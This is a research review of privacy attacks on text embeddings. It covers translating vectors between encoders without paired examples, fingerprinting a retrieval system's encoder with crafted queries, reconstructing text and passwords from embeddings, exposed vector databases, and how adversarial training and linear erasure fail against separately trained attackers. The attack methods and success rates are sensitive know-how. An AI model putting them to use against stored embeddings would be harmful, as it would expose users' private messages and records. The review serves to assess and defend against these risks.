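The method first groups each collection of vectors into 20 clusters of similar texts and compares the clusters within each collection. Suppose the attacker's own texts include clusters about medicine, biology and law, and the similarities between their centres are 0.7 for medicine and biology, 0.4 for medicine and law, and 0.1 for biology and law. The victim's vectors form clusters P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.7 for P and R, 0.4 for Q and R, and 0.1 for P and Q. The two patterns agree only if R is medicine, P is biology and Q is law. With 20 clusters, a computer has to search for the best agreement and can get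 it wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results.

The program then describes every vector by its similarities to the matched centres and pairs it with the average of the 50 vectors in the other collection whose descriptions are most similar. It calculates a rotation from these approximate pairs, applies it, finds better pairs and repeats.

Dar ran this on a CPU in under ten minutes per pair of encoders, with about 26,000 vectors from each. It found the right match for 96% to 100% of texts, and the results barely changed between runs. One pair, GTR and GTE, needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and in the occasional runs that failed, the method still matched about 90% of texts correctly. These tests used only text from Natural Questions, so they don't show whether the method would do better than vec2vec on medical records. Dar also took the vec2vec results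 from Jha and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning vec2vec, and didn't try to extract any text.

Jha and colleagues see the success of vec2vec as evidence for a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that large models converge on the same representation of the world. They propose that networks trained with the same objective and type of data converge on a universal space, even if their designs and datasets differ, and that a translator can learn this space without any paired examples.

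mini-vec2vec supports part of this claim. If a near-rotation can match 96% of texts, the encoders must arrange ordinary English text in much the same way. But finding the nearest of 8,192 texts requires only a rough agreement, and two arrangements can agree about topics while differing on the details that separate one patient's record from another's. The poor results on medical records fit this reading. The evidence also comes mostly from five encoders of similar size. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, found between 0% and 72% of the right matches. The one test with Qwen3-Embedding-4B did well, at 88% and 92%, but among only 1,024 candidates.

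The privacy risk depends more on whether the victim's encoder resembles one the attacker has than on whether the universal claim is true. The tests so far suggest that the encoders will often be similar enough, at least for general text, and that keeping an encoder secret is therefore weak protection for a large collection of vectors. The tests don't show that an attacker can read particular facts from such a collection.

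### Finding out which encoder a search system uses

If the encoder is public, an attacker who knows its name has white-box access and may not need any of these workarounds. The length of the stolen vectors only slightly narrows down which encoder produced them, since six of the 13 public encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues tested return vectors of 768 numbers.

The embedding inference attack identifies a search system's encoder from the documents the system returns, without the vectors, the similarity scores or even the order of the results. The attacker must have a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one, and a copy of the searchable documents. Having a copy is realistic when the system searches public documents, such as Wikipedia or published policies. In such a system, the sensitive texts are the users' questions.

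The attacker sends a query to the system and runs the same query on the copy with each candidate encoder. They then compare the sets of results with the Jaccard index:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

S_v is the set of documents from the victim's system and S_c is the set from the candidate. If the system returns documents A, B and C and the candidate returns A, B and D, they share two of four documents, so J is 0.5. The attacker eliminates every candidate whose J is below 1 and continues with new queries until only one is left.

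Raelijohn and colleagues tested this on about 7,400 MS MARCO passages. When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions could each tell all 13 encoders apart. With five documents per query, 4,547 could, because longer lists can differ in more ways. An attacker choosing questions at random would usually need only a few.

Strange queries worked even better. The researchers tried 11 random strings of letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself. With three documents per query, all 33 distinguished every encoder. Such queries have no good match among the documents, so the results depend on each encoder's peculiarities. In a test with a complete question-answering program and three encoders, the language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the program still displayed the documents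 it had found. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, didn't stop the attack.

The operator can make the attack harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the query. A threshold of 0.6 stopped all the strange queries but left 194 useful questions, while a threshold of 0.75 left only eight. How much the threshold harms search depends on the encoder. At 0.75, E5-large lost no search quality, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 found only 39% of the relevant passages instead of 97%. Hiding the retrieved documents would also work, but users could no longer check where an answer came from.

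Raelijohn and colleagues didn't test the attack on commercial encoders such as OpenAI's, and they didn't vary how the system divides documents into passages. An attacker who divided the documents differently from the system would get different results even with the right encoder. Since the method eliminates a candidate after a single mismatch, it could then rule out the correct one. A practical version would probably have to look for the best match over many queries.

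## How much text can be recovered from the embeddings in use today?

The size of an embedding does almost nothing to protect a short text. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits of information, so 32 tokens need at most about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits, about 51 times as many. Even at one bit per number, it would have 768 bits, which is still enough. At 32 bits per number, size becomes a limit only at about 1,640 tokens, and the limit is higher for ordinary English, which is much more predictable than random tokens.

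Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this space a language model can use. They put one vector in front of the model's input, as though it were a token, and left the model itself unchanged. They then adjusted the numbers in the vector until the model could predict more than 99% of a text's tokens, given the vector and the correct tokens before each one. A single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, 512 with Llama-3.2-1B and 80 with the much smaller Pythia-160M. The theoretical maximum is

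L = d × b / log₂|V|

where d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 entries of 16 bits, this comes to 1,931 tokens, almost four times what the model managed.

A vector could hold more text when the text was predictable. With Llama-3.1-8B, it held up to 1,568 tokens of old novels or of fan fiction too recent to be in the model's training data, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty about all three kinds of text, between about 4,500 and 4,900 bits.

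An ordinary encoder wouldn't produce such a vector. Kuratov and colleagues tuned each one to a single text, with access to the model that would decode it. They note that networks trained to compress text can usually fit only about ten tokens into a vector without loss. The experiment therefore shows that a vector's limited size doesn't protect the text, but it doesn't measure how much of a text a search encoder keeps.

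### What the injectivity proof covers

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only language model, the kind behind most chatbots, almost surely gives every prompt a different last-token vector, a property called injectivity. This does not necessarily mean that an attacker can recover all the text from the embeddings in use today.

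For two different prompts s and s′, the proof considers

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the last token's vector and θ stands for the model's parameters. The two prompts collide if h is 0. Because the model consists of very smooth operations, h must either be 0 for all parameters or be 0 only on a set of parameters with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of parameters for which the vectors differ, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore avoid a collision with probability 1. Training by gradient descent preserves this, because it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

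Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly by comparing the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. No two vectors were the same in any of the models they tried. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs per model.

SIPIT, a recovery algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, averaging 28 seconds each. However, it needs the model's parameters and the vector at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces the right vector, then does the same for the second position, and so on. An attacker with one pooled vector can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from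 the final vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), also starts from the vectors at every position.

The proof comes closest to covering encoders that apply last-token pooling to a decoder-only model, as Qwen3-Embedding does. Even for these, it doesn't cover contrastive training or rescaling the vector to length 1, though a similar argument might work. It also doesn't cover mean pooling or BERT-type encoders.

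The theorem also assumes numbers with unlimited precision. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has at most 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible values, fewer than the number of possible 1,700-token sequences. An encoder that accepts texts of this length must therefore give some of them the same stored embedding, although nearly all of those sequences would be gibberish. For short texts, the theorem makes it more plausible that a perfect match is the original, as Vec2Text assumes. But two different vectors can be so close that no practical attack can tell which text is which, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

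### Repeating the 2023 attacks

Independent researchers have repeated both of the main attacks from 2023. Seputis and colleagues reran Vec2Text with the models that Morris and colleagues released. Their scores closely matched the originals on the kinds and lengths of text the models were made for. BLEU was 98.5 for 32-token Wikipedia passages (originally 97.3) and 54.3 for longer web passages embedded with OpenAI's ada-002 (originally 55.0).

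The results for other kinds of text were less consistent. All of these use ada-002:

| Dataset | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 16 | 96 | 95 |
| Signal-1M (tweets) | 24 | 81 | 58 |
| Climate-Fever (Wikipedia) | 73 | 45 | 55 |
| Robust04 (news) | 127 | 16 | 15 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 127 | 23 | 9 |
| SciFact (scientific) | 127 | 17 | 9 |
| TREC-News (news) | 128 | 15 | 8 |

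Small samples and unreleased versions of the attack may explain the differences. For the four datasets with the longest texts, token F1 in the repeat was between 0.36 and 0.44, so the released attack got less than half of the words right. The 2023 figures for such texts were above 0.5, which seems optimistic for anyone who relies on the public model.

Each model worked best on texts of the length it had trained on, but Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for the 128-token model's poor results on passages cut to 32 tokens. Shortness alone can't be the reason, since the same model reconstructed Quora questions of about 16 tokens almost perfectly. The model may have struggled because the shortened passages stopped mid-sentence, while the questions were complete. If so, the weakness would offer little protection to a database of complete short messages.

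Passwords are a harder test because an attacker can't use grammar or meaning to fill gaps. Seputis and colleagues took 3,000 passwords, 1,000 at each of three strengths, from a 2015 leak at the web host 000webhost and embedded each one by itself. From ada-002 embeddings, the attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, which averaged 11 tokens. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings, perhaps because that version of the attack had less training data.

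The ada-002 result is striking because the attack wasn't trained on passwords. It shows that the encoder can preserve an arbitrary string when that string is the whole input. In practice, a password is more likely to appear in the middle of a support message, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can be recovered when the vector also encodes the surrounding text.

In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues retrained Li and colleagues' GPT-2 attack and two older attacks that predict sets of words. The GPT-2 attack's token F1 was almost the same as Li and colleagues had reported, at 0.53 to 0.63 on casual conversations and 0.32 to 0.36 on Wikipedia text. The older attacks did much better than in the original report. One of them, multi-set prediction, scored 0.50 to 0.57 on conversations, up from 0.36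 to 0.41, and beat the GPT-2 attack by one to three points on Wikipedia text.

The original study's comparison was therefore unfair to the older method, and Tragoudaras and colleagues consider it only partly confirmed that the GPT-2 attack gets more words right. The attack still did better on names, recovering 26% to 51% of those in the conversations, while multi-set prediction never recovered more than 2%.

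The same study reports that encoders leak their own training data, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers removed names and places from sentences on which two encoders had trained, then embedded what was left. The attack model assigned a higher probability to the missing words than to invented alternatives, and the difference almost disappeared without the embedding. But the embedded sentences still contained clues to the missing words. One about a general's birth retained the country, the date and the distance to a nearby city, all of which fit the real names better than the invented ones. The researchers would have needed to run the same test on sentences the encoders had not trained on to separate the effect of such clues from that of memorization.

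### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes went further than Seputis and colleagues by retraining Vec2Text for newer encoders. They tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with the older GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attack on web passages of up to 128 tokens, then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, and each reconstruction went through at most five rounds of greedy correction. The table shows exact matches.

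| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The instructions are requests that people might type into a chatbot. Elaasar and Lopes selected the health-related ones by searching for words such as "symptom" and "vaccine", so these are not patient records. Many of these probably begin with the same few phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to reconstruct. The paraphrases reword the general instructions, and the attack recovered fewer of them from each of the three encoders.

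The table does not show that GTR-base is the safest of the three encoders. In 2023, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from GTR-base exactly, compared with 9% of shorter passages in the table. The earlier attack was trained on Wikipedia passages of the right length and used 50 rounds of beam search. Differences in the attack can evidently matter far more than the differences between encoders in the table.

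Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack only once per encoder, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. With 800 texts, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way for the 47.4% figure. That is small compared with the gaps in the first row, but the gap between 9.9% and 9.0% on Wikipedia could easily be due to chance. The three attacks also may not have been trained equally well. The first-guess model for text-embedding-3-small was taken after about 137,000 training steps, and the one for GTR-base after about 34,000.

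BLEU ranks the encoders differently. On the paraphrased instructions, reconstructions from GTR-base embeddings scored 24.4, against 13.8 for mistral-embed, although fewer of them were exact. The encoder with the longest embeddings had the most exact matches, but the three encoders also differ in design and training data, so the experiment doesn't show that longer embeddings leak more. A fair test would repeat the attack on shortened embeddings from a single encoder.

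There was also no test of how well the attack would do without the right embedding. A language model might sometimes produce the correct wording of a standard health question from a vague idea of the topic, which makes it hard to tell how much exact wording each encoder preserves. This matters less for the embedding's privacy, because the attacker still has to get the topic from somewhere.

The figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve, because the tests used only five greedy rounds. With 50 rounds and a beam search, the 2023 attack on ada-002 recovered 66% of Quora questions, which are of similar length. The tests also leave out Google's encoders and recent open models such as Qwen3-Embedding, so there is no comparable figure for many of the models developers use today.

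### Languages other than English

Text in some languages is easier to recover than text in English. Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024), in *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, trained Vec2Text against the multilingual-E5-base encoder. They used sentences of up to 32 tokens from news and everyday topics, and tested 500 in each of four languages with 50 rounds of beam search. They trained one attack for each language and another on a mixture of all four.

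| Language of the text | Exact match, attack trained on that language | Exact match, attack trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| German | 47.4% | 29.6% |
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% |

The low score for English surprised the researchers, who had more training data for English than for the other languages. They checked whether translated text was easier to reconstruct and found no evidence that it was. The 32-token limit may partly explain the result, because T5, the language model used in the attack, tends to split Spanish words into more pieces than English ones. A 32-token Spanish text may therefore contain fewer words to recover.

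An attacker who doesn't know the language of the stolen texts can use the mixed version, which had only a quarter of its training data in each language. This reduced exact matches by five to eight points for Spanish, French and English, and by 18 for German.

An attack works much less well on text in a language it wasn't trained on, and it tends to write its reconstruction in its training language. For example, an attack trained on German turned an English sentence about Donald Trump asking Andrew McCabe about his 2016 vote into a German one. The German sentence included both names, the FBI and the year, but had "during" in place of "about". Most reconstructions were worse. After automatic translation back into the original language, they had BLEU scores of about 6 to 14.

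The researchers also got poor results for Finnish and Hungarian in a smaller experiment with a different encoder. An attack can't produce Russian or Hindi text if its model handles only the Latin alphabet, but an attacker could start from a model that handles those languages' scripts.

One example in the paper suggests that the main scores could be higher. After six rounds, the attack exactly recovers a headline about exhaust fumes from Ford cars. The similarity between the reconstruction and the target should then be 1, but the paper lists 0.9653, slightly below the 0.9656 for a version with one wrong word. The two embeddings evidently differed when they should have been identical. A search that ranks candidates by such scores could discard the right answer.

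### Is the danger overstated?

Reconstruction works best on short texts, but many databases hold longer ones. Companies often split documents into passages of several hundred tokens before embedding them. Published tests of Vec2Text go up to only 128 tokens, and reconstructions are already poor at that length, so someone who stole the embeddings of a set of contracts could not expect to recover readable copies.

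*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which introduced ZSInvert, replies that exact recovery is the wrong standard. An intruder wants to learn something confidential, which the paper describes as "a much lower bar and a more realistic threat". That is right about what intruders want, but the lower bar makes success harder to measure, since almost any reconstruction on the right topic reveals something. Another reply is that a lot of sensitive text is short. Search queries, chat messages and questions to a medical chatbot are often no longer than the 60 to 80 characters in Elaasar and Lopes's tests.

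Reconstructions can also be fluent and wrong. In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, the attack on text-embedding-3-small turned a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into one about its symptoms and treatment. In another, the attack kept every fact about the publication of an 1847 novel and changed only the word order. Both count as failures on exact match, though the first still reveals the disease. The attacker, who sees only the output, can't easily tell which details to trust.

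How much this matters depends on the purpose. A wrong digit makes a reconstructed account number useless, but someone searching a million vectors for the few messages about a merger needs only the topic. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores, which measure similarity in meaning, of 87 to 98 out of 100 for all the prose. They didn't count how many names, numbers or diagnoses were recovered, which would be more informative.

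An attacker must also get hold of the vectors. In the ALGEN paper, Chen and colleagues mention intercepted traffic between an AI agent and its database, misconfigured databases and insiders as possible sources. Most attacks also need queries to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, but anyone with an account can query a commercial encoder. A company that runs a vector database for others already has the vectors.

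The most serious objection is that an intruder will often find the text stored with the vector. A search can return a readable passage only if the passage is stored somewhere, and the simplest place is the same record as the vector. Reports of real exposures support this.

### What researchers have found in exposed databases

In 2024, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found about 30 vector database servers that anyone could open without a login and that contained obviously sensitive information. Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data* reports that the contents included private email conversations. The OECD lists the findings in its record of AI incidents, and its *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) adds that the owners have since secured most of the servers.

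Researchers at Orca Security, which sells software for finding such problems, report worse cases, in which open databases held patients' diagnoses and photographs, national identity numbers, facial recognition records and plaintext passwords. One database held a company's support tickets, in which customers had included their login details. The researchers used these to get into customers' accounts on other services. Orca doesn't say how many databases it found, so its report doesn't show how common such exposures are.

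UpGuard's findings are less alarming. It found 406 open Chroma databases, most of which contained simple experiments. Several of those in real use held details of apartments and hotels in and around India that a website would show to any visitor. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us*, an account of one exposed Chroma database, argues that three safeguards have to fail before data leaks: the database must be reachable from the internet, lack proper authentication, and contain more sensitive data than it needs.

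None of these reports describes anyone reconstructing text from stolen embeddings. In the cases Orca describes, the open databases contained the original text, so there was no need to reconstruct it. An organisation with such a database should require a login before addressing inversion.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence about databases that hold only vectors. A researcher scanning the internet for leaks would probably see nothing sensitive in such a database and move on. An attacker could copy it and reconstruct the text elsewhere, and the only outside trace would be queries to a public encoder, which look like anyone else's. The risk falls on organisations that rely on the vectors being unreadable, such as those that delete customers' messages after a month but keep the embeddings, or that send embeddings to a contractor who isn't allowed to see the text.

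Industry guidance recognises inversion but covers it only briefly. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists it among five risks and warns that attackers can recover "significant amounts of source information". It recommends access controls, which would make vectors harder to steal, along with checks on data sources and logs of what users retrieve. None of the advice concerns making a stolen vector harder to turn back into text. The three example scenarios cover poisoned documents, leaks between users who share a database, and changes in a chatbot's tone, rather than inversion.

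OWASP moved the category from eighth place to ninth in its 2026 list without changing its scope, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. For the first time, the ranking included recorded incidents, which counted for one quarter, while a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ninth place applies to the whole category, from poisoned documents to shared databases, so a company can't use it to estimate how often attackers invert embeddings.

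## Why is a trained attacker the standard test for a released representation?

Before publishing embeddings or sending them to a contractor, an organisation needs to know what other people could learn from them. Researchers usually find out by training an attacker, a model that learns from pairs of vectors and secrets, such as the writer's gender. They then count how often it correctly guesses the secret for a new vector. The test works for any representation, meaning any vector that a neural network computes from its input, including embeddings and the vectors inside a text classifier.

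Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, laid out the test for a service that divides its work between two machines. A user's device turns a message into a vector, and a server uses the vector to classify the message without receiving the words. An eavesdropper might still copy the vector. The test has three phases:

1. Train the main model on its ordinary task, measure its accuracy and freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
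2. Run texts with known secrets through the frozen model and store each vector next to its secret.
3. Train a new attacker on these pairs and measure how well it predicts the secrets of other texts.

In the third phase, the attacker minimises

L = −Σ log P(z | r(x))

where r(x) is the frozen model's vector for the text x, and z is the secret. Coavoux and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer as the attacker and kept whichever version did best on a separate set of texts. Because the attacker trains on vectors from the finished model, it adapts to any defence the model contains.

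### How to read the scores

An attacker's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that of a classifier trained on the text itself. The classifier's accuracy shows roughly how much the text reveals about the attribute. The table gives some results, as percentages, for models without a defence. The main task was to predict the rating of a review or the topic of a blog post, and "age" means whether the writer was under 35 or over 45.

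| Secret | Commonest answer | Attacker | Classifier with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, German reviews | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Gender, US reviews | 63.5 | 64.7 | 74.1 |
| Age, Danish reviews | 58.4 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| Gender, blogs | 50.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |

The German attacker is right three times out of four, but it does no better than the baseline. The US attacker beats the baseline by 1.2 points, which is not good evidence of a leak. With 2,767 test reviews, sampling error is about 1.8 points either way, and the figure is slightly inflated because it is the best result from encoders of several sizes. The blog attacker beats the baseline by 13.9 points, which is far too much to be chance, even with only 642 posts. The classifier given the text gained 15.7 points, so the blog vectors kept nearly all the clues to gender that either model could use.

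Coavoux and colleagues also added the reviewer's gender and age to the input as two extra tokens. The attacker's accuracy on gender then rose to 81.3% for US reviews but stayed at the baseline of 61.0% for French ones, even though the input now included the answer. A network can evidently discard information that its task doesn't need, or at least encode it in a form that this attacker can't recover.

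### Three defences and their cost

Coavoux and colleagues tested three changes to the main model's training. In multidetasking, an adversary learns to predict the secret from the vectors while the main model is still training. The main model minimises

L = −α log P(y | x) − β log P(¬z | r(x))

where y is the right answer to the main task, ¬z is the wrong answer about the secret, and α and β set the balance. The second term rewards the model when the adversary gets the secret wrong.

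Adversarial generation replaces this adversary with a small language model that tries to write out the text from its vector. It doesn't need a list of secrets, so in principle it could protect against any attack. Declustering is meant to push apart the vectors of texts that share a secret. (The formula printed in the paper would pull them together, so it probably contains a sign error.)

The table shows the effect on topic classification. Each cell gives the main model's accuracy, then the attacker's score. For news, the attacker's score is an F1 (0 to 100) for detecting which of five people an article names. For blogs, it is the average accuracy in predicting gender and age, where always guessing the most common answer scores 50.2.

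| Training | AG news | Deutsche Welle news | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5 / 66.3 | 44.3 / 21.7 | 58.3 / 59.2 |
| Multidetasking | −14.5 / −14.5 | −5.7 / −21.7 | −0.8 / −3.4 |
| Adversarial generation | +0.2 / +7.8 | +5.9 / −13.1 | +1.1 / −0.9 |
| Declustering | −2.5 / −8.6 | −5.4 / −18.4 | −0.2 / −1.2 |

Hiding names considerably reduced topic-classification accuracy on AG news because the people in an article are closely related to its topic. It is hard to remove the identity of a particular politician from a representation without also removing evidence that the article is about politics. On Deutsche Welle news, multidetasking reduced the attacker's F1 to zero, but an attacker that always predicts "not named" also scores zero, so the result may partly reflect how rarely each name occurs.

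With ordinary review text, none of the defences changed the attacker's accuracy by much more than two points, though there was little leakage to remove. But when the French reviews included the gender and age tokens, one defence, declustering, raised the attacker's average accuracy by 18.2 points. This increase would have gone unnoticed without a test on the finished vectors.

### A defeated adversary and a successful attacker

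Multidetasking is a form of adversarial training, so a quick way to test it is to check whether the adversary can still predict the secret at the end of training. Coavoux and colleagues warned that this test could overestimate privacy. Li, Baldwin and Cohn had used it earlier in 2018 to evaluate a similar defence.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured the overestimate. They trained encoders on tweets, and the main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The encoder and main classifier were trained to minimise the task's loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, so they were penalised when the adversary's loss fell. Every secret had two equally common values, so guessing would score about 50%.

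For race and sentiment, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time after 50 rounds of training. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same tweets. The new attacker was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used to train the encoder. The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary right about 50% of the time in each.

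| Secret and main task | New attacker, no defence | New attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The defence removed some of the information about race but hardly any about gender or age.

The adversary used in training and an attacker trained afterward can disagree because the adversary has to learn from vectors that keep changing. Suppose an encoder gives women's tweets a positive first number and men's a negative one. The adversary learns this rule, and the encoder then swaps the signs. The adversary is now wrong every time, and as it unlearns the old rule, its accuracy passes through 50%, even though a new classifier could still learn to recover gender as easily as before. Real encoders hide information in less obvious ways, but the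 adversary's accuracy still measures only how well one classifier does at one moment in training.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had overfitted, removing the personal attribute from its training tweets but not from new ones. New attackers also succeeded on the training tweets, so overfitting alone did not explain the leak. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that the attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets they disagreed about, and training adjusts a rare word's vector less often.

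Stronger adversaries helped only a little. For race and sentiment, a larger network or a heavier penalty either made no difference or made the leak worse. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new attacker's score to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn its main task at all. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that researchers must check it with a separately trained attacker. A real attacker works with released vectors, which no longer change, so the test attacker should also work with fixed vectors.

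Song and Raghunathan used adversarial training to defend their own sentence encoders and reported that it reduced embedding inversion by 30% and attribute inference by 80%. They met the basic requirement by measuring this with separate attacks rather than the training adversary's own score. But the attribute attacks used linear classifiers to infer authorship, with only 10 or 50 labelled sentences per author. An attacker with more labels or a nonlinear classifier might have reversed much of that 80% reduction. The 30% figure comes from attacks that recover sets of words, which later methods outperform.

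The encoders' performance fell less from hiding authorship than from hiding words, and the loss for authorship was small. This is unsurprising because a text's meaning depends more on its words than on who wrote it. However, Song and Raghunathan measured the loss only on four classification tasks, and most stored embeddings are used for search.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Another group of defences edits the vectors after training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which deletes the directions that a linear classifier uses. Each round has two steps:

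1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the secret.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (w · x / |w|²) w, which removes the part of x that the classifier reads.

If x is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then w · x is 7 and |w|² is 2, so the new vector is (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The classifier's score is zero for this and every other edited vector. A new linear classifier may still predict the secret using another direction, so the rounds continue until no linear classifier can predict it.

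Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to GloVe word vectors to hide whether a word had a male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, and say that the method doesn't protect attributes from nonlinear classifiers.

The method also removes many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to hide gender in BERT vectors of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *LEACE* (2023) shows that far fewer directions need to be removed. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

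The proof of the "if" part uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. When the average vectors are equal, every group therefore gets the same average score. The theorem covers convex losses, such as the one used in logistic regression. With these losses, giving everyone the average score does at least as well as giving scores that vary around it, so the predictor gains nothing by using the vector.

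The erasure method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part correlated with the secret, and reverses the rescaling. For a secret with two values, this removes a single direction. In a test on biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

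A small example shows how much information can remain after erasure. Suppose four people in group A now have the scores −1, −1, −1 and 3 in some direction, and four in group B all have 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But an attacker who assigns everyone below −0.5 to group A is right about seven of the eight people. This rule is linear, but the theorem doesn't exclude it because the share of correct answers isn't a convex loss. A nonlinear rule that assigns everyone below −0.5 or above 0.5 to group A is right about all eight. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages also don't guarantee chance-level AUROC, which measures how often a member of one group ranks above a member of the other.

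The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Suppose female nurses average +1 in some direction and male nurses −1, while for surgeons the signs are reversed. With equal numbers in all four groups, men and women both average 0, but an attacker who knows someone's profession can infer their gender from the sign, and the profession is often easy to work out from the same vector. Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem and, in their biography tests, trained each classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines the problem in the embeddings of large general-purpose models and proposes enforcing the constraint separately within each group.

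### Why not measure the information directly?

Mutual information measures how much someone with unlimited skill could learn about a secret from a vector, so it doesn't depend on any one attacker's success. Coavoux and colleagues rejected it because it is hard to compute for continuous vectors. Computing it requires knowing how likely every possible vector is for each value of the secret, and no dataset comes close to covering a space with hundreds of dimensions.

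Even an exact value for mutual information would often be unhelpful. If an encoder gives every text its own vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last-token vectors of many language models, the vector contains exactly as much information about the writer as the text does. Its mutual information with the writer's gender would be the same whether the encoder makes gender obvious or hides it behind unbreakable encryption. *LEACE* mentions encryption as the worst case for erasure, since a secret stored that way would be practically impossible to find and remove. For privacy, it is more useful to measure what someone with realistic data and computing power can extract.

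A trained attacker gives a partial answer in the form of a lower bound. If it is right with probability p about a secret with two equally common values, the vector carries at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the secret. For gender in blogs, p is 0.639, so the vectors carry at least 0.06 of the one bit needed to know the answer for certain. A better attacker can raise this bound, but no number of failed attackers can lower it. One success therefore demonstrates a leak, while a failure may only mean that the attacker was weak.

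The difference matters especially for vectors that leave their owner's control. A company can replace the encoder in a live service, but it can't recall copies of vectors that other people have downloaded or stolen. Those copies stay the same while attacks improve. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan's attacks could recover only sets of words, and three years later Vec2Text could reconstruct most short passages exactly. Someone who had approved a release after testing only the older attacks could not have protected those vectors from Vec2Text.

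Attackers can also get better data later. A breach may supply labelled examples, or some of the writers may identify themselves. An attribute that seems harmless now, such as membership of an organisation, may become dangerous under another government. A test before release measures the least an attacker could learn, so the owner has to leave a margin for later changes. I would want a much wider margin for a public dataset than for vectors a company deletes after a week.

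### What can the test miss?

The choice of attacker can determine whether a defence appears to work. After iterative nullspace projection, the small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine, did no better than chance. A researcher who had tried only the support vector machine would have reported that the defence worked against nonlinear attacks.

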